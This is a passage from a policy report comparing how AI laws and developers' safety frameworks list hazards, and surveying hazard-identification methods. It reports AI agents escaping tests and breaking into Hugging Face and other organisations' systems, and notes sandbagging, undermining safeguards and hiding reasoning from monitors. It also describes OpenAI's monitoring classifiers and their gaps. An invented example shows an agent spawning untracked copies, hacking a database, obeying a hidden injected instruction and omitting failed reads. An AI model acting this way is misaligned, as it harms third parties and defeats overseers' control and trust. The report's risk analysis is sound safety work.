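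2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Relevant features include how fast the harm would spread, whether it could set off other harms and whether anyone could reverse it. The sources include what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and access people give it.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It adds four specified risks whatever the result of the search: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
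5. It writes scenarios for every risk identified by either method, so that it can analyse how each might lead to harm and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The four specified risks work like a regulator's fixed list of accidents because the developer can't argue that they don't apply. The search for other risks resembles the duty in the American General Design Criteria, which make reactor applicants responsible for safety matters the criteria leave out.

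In the hospital case, the developer would start from "public health" and the examples of major accidents and critical sectors. It would then need to notice that many customers rely on copies of one model, which are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. A report of a near miss at one hospital would help, because the Code directs developers to use such reports. If the developer decided in step 3 that the risk was systemic, it would have to write a scenario and could test how the copies respond to false news of a shortage.

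The developer might also miss the risk in step 1 or reject it in step 3, and no regulator makes either decision in advance. But the Code requires developers to report to the AI Office how they identify risks, so officials can ask why a risk is missing. After an accident, the AI Office could compare the developer's actual search with the one the developer had promised. An Illinois auditor checking for catastrophic risks would have no comparable report on the medicine orders.

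### How the EU can extend its lists

The European Commission can make some changes to the AI Act by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. Under Article 7, it can add a high-risk use to Annex III if the use belongs to an area already in the annex and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already there. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

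The Commission would have some difficulty using this power for the hospital model. Annex III has an area for critical infrastructure, but its listed uses concern things like road traffic, electricity and water. Another area covers access to essential services. If the Commission could not fit medicine ordering into an existing area, only new legislation could add it. Either way, the duties would not start at once, because the 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for Annex III uses by 16 months, according to the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*.

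Delegated acts can also change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk and the criteria for designating them. They can't change the definition of systemic risk, but it is broad enough that a new hazard will often fit within it. The AI Office can encourage and help organise a revision of the Code, which could add a fifth risk to those that developers must always assess. Parliament would not have to vote on the revision, though a signatory might refuse to accept it.

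Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III or the Article 5 list needs amending. This goes further than California's requirement because the review covers the list itself. For Article 5, the Commission can only propose a change, which Parliament and the Council must then pass into law, as they did in 2026 after the Grok scandal.

### How two bans reached the statute

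Politicians added the bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The law was in force by 27 July, three days after its publication, and expanded the list of prohibited practices from eight to ten.

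Legislators gave their official reasons for the bans in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They cited the widespread use of such systems since the AI Act's adoption and noted that Article 112 already required a review of the Article 5 list. Despite this review procedure, the bans came from the Council and Parliament rather than the Commission, after the public had seen the harm.

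The amended law entered into force in July, six months after the Commission's investigation of Grok in January. The quickest of the five nuclear additions described earlier took 2.7 years from accident to regulation. But circumstances favoured a quick change in 2026. The images were easy to understand, few politicians wanted to defend them, and a bill amending the AI Act was already before the legislature. A hazard that appeared after the Omnibus passed would have needed a new bill.

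Each ban names a fixed harm, but the developer still has to work out how users might cause it and improve its defences as their methods change. A company may not put a system on the market if the system is intended to produce the forbidden material, or if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards have to reflect the state of the art and allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

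Legislators also limited what the laws cover. The rule on intimate images covers realistic depictions of identifiable people, and excludes cartoonish images and any use to which the person has explicitly consented. Someone who uses a poorly protected system for lawful purposes does not break the law. These limits would be hard to derive from a general duty to prevent harm.

In July 2025, the Code of Practice listed both kinds of material as examples for developers to consider when searching for risks. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter that summer, so it had reason to consider such images months before the scandal. But a developer may consider an example and conclude that the risk is not systemic, while the bans apply whether or not a single model's effects are systemic.

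### The draft bill with three named risks

The narrowest list is in a draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and met California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk must also stem from a cyberattack, the creation or release of a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's controls.

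This list is shorter than California's, which also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and crimes that a model commits without human oversight. The risk must also be imminent, which makes the test stricter still. Anthropic had asked for broader coverage in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing in four areas, the fourth being automated AI research and development. The company's accompanying framework would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

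Under the October draft, independent evaluators would register with the US Department of Commerce and periodically assess each large developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. In Illinois, the 72 hours start earlier, when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred. Under the draft, an evaluator who suspected a danger halfway through a two-month assessment could apparently finish the assessment before the 72 hours began.

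To stop the model, the department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

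The draft bill allows a model to be blocked only for the three named risks, but some of its duties aren't limited to those risks. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says that developers would also have to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes Cimino's full statement and a critic's replies.

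Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill was still an early, private draft as of 5 November 2026, and was one of several competing proposals (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). By then, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

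### The texts compared

The table applies each text to the hospital accident. The thresholds for the draft bill are those for blocking a model.

| Text | What it names | Threshold of harm | Closed or open | Who can change it, and how often | Would it cover the hospital accident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ten prohibited practices | No general minimum number of victims | Closed | Parliament and Council by new law; the Commission reviews the list yearly | No |
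| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Five broad types of harm | Significant impact on the Union market; no figure | Open within the definition | Parliament and Council by new law | Probably, if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Four specified risks, plus a search for others | Same as the Act | Open | Revision with the AI Office's help, as needed | Yes, if the developer's search identifies it as systemic |
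| California SB 53 | Three routes to catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Closed | Legislature; the yearly advice does not include this definition | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Virtually the same as California | Same as California | Closed | Legislature | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Virtually the same as California | Same as California | Closed | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 | No |
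| Anthropic's draft bill | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; must be imminent | Closed | Congress | No |

Another federal proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, largely follows the states' wording on catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress adopts that wording, an omission that started in California could apply nationwide.

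### The dispute over a narrow list

Anthropic's main argument is that the government could abuse the power to halt a model. Cimino writes that this power is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard before the government uses it. He adds that the thresholds come from California law and don't remove a company's liability or the government's other powers, such as export controls. He also accepts that it is probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

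The company recently faced the danger it describes. CNA reports that the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. But he grants that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. A short list of hazards helps limit these powers because a judge can more easily check whether the government has evidence of a cyberattack or a biological weapon than whether a model is "unsafe".

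Critics object that the list omits some hazards. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) gives the examples of AI-powered fraud and any danger that would kill only a few people. California's definition does cover fraud if a model commits theft by false pretence without human oversight and the loss exceeds $1 billion, but the federal draft has no such entry.

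Mowshowitz objects to the thresholds, citing the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. The break-in killed nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage. Under the draft, the developer would apparently have to report such an event, but the damage it did would not justify an order against the model. The government would have to persuade a judge that something far worse was imminent. This could be difficult even if the break-in had revealed a serious loss of control, because a small accident can be strong evidence of a hazard without showing when a large accident will happen.

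The draft would also override some state laws, including those on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argues that the draft covers fewer types of risk than some existing state laws. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes his criticism and several others. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks the draft would leave people less protected than they are now, because it could also stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model.

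A narrow emergency power would matter less if other parts of the law could adapt. According to Bullock, the FRONTIER Act gives the government strong authority to write new rules, while Anthropic's draft gives it almost none. Hashim points out that without such authority, only Congress could strengthen the rules, because many state laws would no longer apply. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, says that if Congress overrides state laws, it should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

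The concern about abuse is a good reason to limit who can shut down a model and to involve a court. It is a weaker reason to limit what developers must investigate, because a duty to study a risk gives a president far less power over a company than a shutdown order does. Congress could keep three grounds for an emergency order and still, as the EU does, require developers to search for other hazards. In the hospital case, the government could not use an emergency order to stop the model, but the developer would have to look for the danger before patients died.

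## Which hazards do AI developers' own frameworks cover, and what changes them?

California, Illinois and the EU's Code of Practice call for large developers to have a safety framework, but each developer writes its own. Beyond the legal minimum, a company can add a hazard, define it in its own terms and remove it without anyone's permission.

### The companies' lists

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first framework in December 2023. The current version appears to be OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In it, OpenAI tracks three hazards:

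- biological and chemical capabilities that could help someone make a weapon;
- cybersecurity capabilities that could help someone carry out attacks on a large scale;
- AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on making itself more capable.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each hazard its framework covers. A model reaches "High" if it greatly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens up a new kind of route. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too.

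Other developers' lists only partly overlap with this one. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in late 2025, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It was still investigating whether cyberattacks needed a formal threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers the same four kinds of weapon and automated AI research, as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control.

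Meta's Frontier AI Framework began in February 2025 with a shorter list of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI groups its hazards under malicious use and loss of control, and added harmful manipulation in June 2026. In 2025, a model's hacking skill could therefore trigger compulsory safeguards under one company's framework while a competitor was still deciding whether to set a threshold for it.

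### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests, which OpenAI says were partly informed by Meta's framework:

1. The harm must be plausible, so that someone can identify a causal path from the capability to the harm.
2. The capability must be measurable, so that OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm.
3. The harm must be severe. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
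4. The harm must be "net new". Nobody could cause it on that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools available without frontier AI, such as those of 2021.
5. The harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Either people feel it at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

One possible hazard is a model's ability to influence how people vote. In a hypothetical scenario, a political campaign uses a model to talk privately with ten million voters over six months. The model tells each voter the falsehoods most likely to persuade them, which changes the result of a close election.

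The causal path is plausible. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but they would have to guess at the effect on an election, so it is doubtful that the scenario passes the second test. It probably passes the fourth, because few campaigns could pay people to hold ten million long conversations. Whether it passes the fifth depends on whether the next election counts as a remedy.

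The scenario most likely fails OpenAI's severity test. A changed election result doesn't kill anyone directly, so an analyst would have to predict a war or an economic collapse under the new government to reach the threshold. A capability has to pass all five tests, so OpenAI would not track this one.

Helping someone make a pathogen meets the criteria far more easily. Few steps separate a pathogen's release from mass deaths, and the release can't be undone. The capability is also easier to test. For example, OpenAI asks models questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release.

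The tests therefore favour hazards that are sudden, enormous and easy to examine. The sixty deaths in the invented hospital accident would fall far short of the severity test. The underlying hazard, in which many copies of one model make the same mistake at once, might pass if someone described a version that killed thousands. So the result depends on how broadly OpenAI defines the category it is testing.

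### Hazards still under study

In April 2025 OpenAI also created a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. It has five entries:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real use;
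- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or sabotaging safety code;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI promises to study how these capabilities could cause harm, develop better ways to measure them and publish summaries where feasible. It sets no thresholds for them, so none can stop a release by itself. Some matter indirectly. For example, OpenAI plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, but only if the model has also reached High or Critical for one of the three tracked hazards.

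Two of the five entries had been part of a tracked hazard called "model autonomy". OpenAI kept self-improvement on the main list and moved long-range autonomy and replication to the second, because it thought their threat models were not mature enough. (A threat model describes who or what could cause the harm, and how.)

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons down from its main list. It reasoned that anyone building a nuclear weapon faces large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material, and that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the hazard outside a classified setting. The physical barriers suggest that the risk is low, but the secrecy shows only that OpenAI would have trouble finding out whether it is. Reactor regulators likewise could not test a break in the largest pipe of a working power plant, but they still put the accident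 on their list and relied on calculation.

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion under its first framework. In April 2025 it removed persuasion completely, rather than moving it to the second list. OpenAI explained that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion does not "fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't go through the five tests one by one.

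OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also bans using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it supports state legislation on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

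There is a reasonable case for this, because a developer can't easily tell from a pre-release test whether someone will organise a propaganda campaign, whereas staff who monitor accounts might catch one under way. But after the revision, no persuasion score could block a release under the framework. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

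Fortune reports that some experts praised the revision's clearer categories and greater attention to threats such as autonomous replication, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI downgraded or excluded key risks, and warns readers not to rely on OpenAI's change log because it is incomplete.

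Even specialist journalists can lose track of which hazards a company's framework covers. In August 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI removed harmful persuasion from its framework, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed it among the framework's high-risk areas.

### Manipulation returns

In July 2025, three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, the EU's Code of Practice made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI can manipulate people, so the Code may not have been the only cause.

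OpenAI brought the hazard back in a separate document in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under California law and as the public summary of the one it needs under the Code. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI now has two lists with different contents:

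| Hazard | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with two thresholds | Covered, with three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | Covered, but without tiers of their own |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked, with two thresholds | Covered, with three risk tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, with two thresholds | Covered as part of loss of control |
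| Other loss of control | Parts of it under study | Covered, with three tiers that OpenAI calls exploratory |
| Manipulation | Removed | Covered, without tiers |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident |

The monetary threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more than a hundred times higher than the one in its legal document. OpenAI says that the two may define catastrophic risk differently because it uses the Preparedness Framework to develop its own practices, some of which go beyond the law. But the legal document went further on manipulation.

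OpenAI put manipulation back on one of its lists because of a European rule, but it has so far done little with the entry. It has not yet set a level of manipulative ability at which it would have to act. It writes that it is at an early stage of developing a way to assess manipulation, and it repeats its view that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it.

OpenAI's governance framework, the newer document, has a firmer procedure for changes than its Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reviews its tracked hazards "periodically" or when it learns something significant. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. Under the governance framework, OpenAI must assess at least every 12 months whether the document is still adequate, taking into account changes in the law,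 new capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. It must publish important changes, with its reasons, within 30 days, so it would have to explain removing manipulation from this second list.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, an agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment on its own initiative and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (AFP, published by ARY News, 2026) adds that Anthropic disclosed similar events later that month, in which three of its models entered three organisations' systems without permission during testing.

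OpenAI had already listed the hazard and described a similar scenario. It warned in its April 2025 entry on cyberattacks that a model able to bypass its sandboxing (isolation from other systems) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. In the governance framework, published less than two months before the break-in, OpenAI counted evading a developer's controls as a form of loss of control.

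OpenAI's rules on which models to examine are weaker than its list of hazards. It applies the Preparedness Framework mainly to deployments, including major agents that only its own staff use. It examines a model still in development if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. How well outsiders are protected from a model under test therefore depends on OpenAI's estimate of what that model could do.

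OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Fukushima Daiichi's designers similarly underestimated the height of a tsunami. A longer list of hazards would not have helped in either case, because the hazard was already listed but had been underestimated.

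Listing the hazard thus did little to prevent the break-in. It seems to have had more effect on how OpenAI handled Astra, another of its models, which had no part in the attack. In early August, Astra's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that the company then paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

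The written threshold gave OpenAI a reason to stop before anyone had proved that Astra was dangerous. Without it, the company would have had to decide on the spot how worrying the results were and what to do about them. But OpenAI applied the threshold a few weeks after a very public break-in, and might have been less strict in a quieter month.

### What OpenAI added afterwards

OpenAI announced changes on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. The company said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned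 training run remained on hold.

The most specific change was to monitoring. Constantin describes classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model processes. They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity, and they add about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Since 7 August it has also used them whenever Astra uses tools.

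This rule removes much of the guesswork that failed in July, because OpenAI now watches any sufficiently capable model in that kind of training without first having to predict that it might attack someone. The rule still requires a judgment about whether a model is as capable as Sol, and a fast attack could do its damage within 30 minutes.

AFP points to another weakness. In 2025, OpenAI's own researchers found that a model that knows it is being monitored can learn to hide its intentions when it writes out its reasoning. This may apply less to classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead.

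OpenAI later brought in four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, an arrangement it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Like the NRC's fire rule after Browns Ferry, these measures strengthen protection against a hazard that was already listed, and they add no new hazard to either list.

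### The rewrite that OpenAI promised

On the same day in August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's stated reason was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026.

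In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, and promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, with the April 2025 framework still in place.

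OpenAI instead used the Astra announcement to address the safeguards that a Critical model needs. This may have been enough to protect people from Astra, but an announcement about one model is a poor substitute for a general standard. OpenAI can write the next announcement to suit the next model, and outsiders have no earlier text to hold the company to.

OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, suggests that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models pass a certain level of general capability. OpenAI would measure this level partly by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and partly by other evaluations. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

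A threshold like this would apply to a powerful model even if nobody had listed the danger it posed. However, a developer cannot tell from a perplexity score whether to prepare for a pathogen, a cyberattack or something else. OpenAI offered the idea as a basis for shared standards, so it has not yet changed either of the company's own lists.

### How evaluators scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. The evaluators work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

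Overall scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Companies did worst at identifying risks, with a median of 16 per cent. For this group, Stelling and colleagues looked at whether a company classifies the known risks that apply to it, justifies leaving any of them out, searches for unknown risks through open-ended testing, and models how each risk could lead to harm.

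Because OpenAI explained its treatment of persuasion in 2025, critics can argue with its definition of severe harm or ask for evidence that persuasion can't cause harm on that scale. A company that never mentions a hazard gives them much less to dispute. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Without change logs that give reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether such changes were sensible.

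The evaluators also found that several companies measure their own risk against their competitors'. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to relax its safeguards for a tracked hazard if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. But if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them without any change to their lists of covered hazards.

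These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company with good safety practices but a vague framework would score badly. They checked whether commitments existed rather than how good they were, and the scoring involved judgment. The benchmark comes from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the evaluation, so SaferAI was partly grading companies against its own idea of good practice. The evaluators accept that low scores may be expected in such a young field. Several companies have revised their frameworks since the evaluation.

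California's SB 53 gives developers some reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A violation would be much harder to prove if the developer had written that it "may consider" a hazard than if it had promised to test for it.

Companies scored lowest on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Most scored close to zero because they concentrated on set categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and had no defined process for noticing anything else. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research literature and found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

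## How can hazards that nobody has listed be found?

Engineers in other industries have developed several techniques for finding unlisted hazards, so a lack of methods doesn't explain AI companies' low scores for identifying unknown risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) separates risks that nobody is aware of or understands from "unknown knowns", which people would understand but have overlooked. Most techniques are better at finding the overlooked ones. The hypothetical hospital accident is an overlooked risk that someone could find beforehand by asking the right question, because anyone who has seen panic buying can understand how 300 copies of a model might exhaust wholesalers' stock.

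### Asking how each part could go wrong

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from a description of what a process should do. A team combines each step with short prompts called guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less". For example, combining "no" with "coolant flow" gives "no coolant flow", and the team works out what could cause this deviation and what harm would follow. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which applies such methods to language models, notes that a HAZOP can examine a planned process as well as an existing one. The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is a quicker related method based on "what if" questions.

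Guidewords help people find departures from the intended process, so the method tends to miss harm that occurs when the process works as intended. For example, a team studying one hospital's ordering model might see nothing wrong with a three-month order that the hospital had authorised.

The team also needs to know what the system is for. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper about robots that follow users' instructions, argues that a hazard analysis based on a fixed list of functions fails when people can ask for anything. General-purpose models have the same problem, and a team can avoid it only by studying one task at a time.

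In a failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, a team divides a system into parts and asks how each could fail, why, and with what effect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the part is the training that uses human feedback to align a model. This training fails if it rewards answers that trick the human reviewers, because the model may then learn to hide its real aims. FMEA tends to miss harm caused by interactions between parts that each work properly. It also suits machines better than neural networks, which Wisakanto and colleagues point out are hard to divide into parts.

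System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with interactions directly. Analysts diagram the people and programs that control a system, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. They then ask when an action would be dangerous, including when it comes too late or never comes. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a user disguises a request for a laboratory protocol, the automated filter approves it, and the person who could override the filter acts too late.

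STPA is less useful for finding the hazards themselves. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) assumes that analysts already have a threat model, which in its example contains 18 hazards. One is that an AI agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. The analysts turn this into a constraint, that the agent must not send such data, and look for ways the controls could fail to enforce it. They may find many new ways the 18 hazards could occur without finding any other hazards.

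### Guidewords applied to a research agent

Suppose a drug company asks an AI agent to read 200 published papers on the side effects of a heart drug. The agent is allowed to use one journal database, write to one folder and work for up to six hours. A scientist will use its summary to choose the dose for a trial.

The table applies some common guidewords to this invented task. The last guideword, "assumed", comes from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which adapts the method to decisions about frontier AI. The final column compares each deviation with a list of dangerous capabilities like OpenAI's, including capabilities kept under study.

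| Guideword | Deviation | Possible harm | On a list of capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent can't open 30 papers and doesn't mention it | The scientist never learns of a side effect | No |
| Less | It reads only the abstracts | The summary omits rare but serious reactions | No |
| More | It starts 50 copies of itself to finish sooner | Some copies keep running and nobody tracks them | Yes, as replication |
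| As well as | It also emails the papers' authors with questions | A competitor learns about the trial | No |
| Other than | It breaks into a second database to get a missing paper | Another company has to shut down its systems | Yes, as cyberattack |
| Other than | It obeys an instruction that someone hid in a paper | It sends the company's files to a stranger | No |
| Late | It finishes after the scientist has chosen the dose | The scientist relies on an incomplete draft | No |
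| Assumed | The scientist assumes that a colleague has checked the summary | Patients receive a dose based on an error | No |

Six of the eight deviations are missing from the capability list. They arise because the agent fails at something easy, because it has access to email and confidential files, or because of what the scientist does with the summary. All six could involve a model far too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Similarly, Touzet and colleagues call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks themselves. An estimate of harm depends not only on a test score but also on who uses the model, for what, and with which safeguards.

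Most of these deviations would cause modest harm, so a developer concerned only with catastrophes might reasonably leave them out. But the same gap can hide larger hazards. Ziosi and colleagues' April 2026 review of open problems in AI risk management found that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, with less systematic attention to the tools and access people give a model or to where people use it. The reviewers class this mainly as a failure to apply what risk managers already know.

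### Working from harms, lists and past incidents

A team can also start with a harm and work backwards. In a fault tree, analysts write the harm at the top and ask what would have to happen for it to occur, adding a branch for each possible cause.

For the hospital accident, the top of the tree might read "patients die because no blood thinner is available". Such a shortage means that either supply has fallen or demand has jumped. Demand would jump if many hospitals placed large orders on the same day, which could happen if they all relied on one model and it received one false report. Analysts can find this hazard without suspecting the model at the outset, but only if someone first thinks of a medicine shortage and writes it down as a harm.

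Diagrams of this kind also show feedback poorly. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that the fishbone diagram, which arranges the possible causes of an event like the bones of a fish, is poorly suited to risks such as competitive dynamics. In the hospital case, each large order would deepen the shortage and could prompt more orders, but one-way branches don't show this loop.

A risk taxonomy is a list of hazards that other people have already described, sorted into categories. It can alert a team to hazards outside its own experience and give different groups a common vocabulary. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a taxonomy takes a long time to develop and may convey a "misleading sense of completeness" when there is little evidence behind it. A team that has considered every category may still have missed hazards that the compilers left out.

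Incident databases record events that have happened, including some that no expert would have thought of. But many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that attracted public attention relative to those that are most likely or most severe. They also contain nothing about events that have never happened before. Ziosi and colleagues consider this lack of precedent a challenge to traditional risk management, which relies heavily on experience with similar systems. Developers also often assess a model before release, when the applications that will later cause harm don't yet exist.

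### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, combine several of these techniques. As in a reactor risk assessment, assessors build sequences of events and estimate how likely each is, but they start from "aspects" of the AI system instead of a list of equipment faults. There are four categories of aspect:

- capabilities, such as planning;
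- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or cybersecurity;
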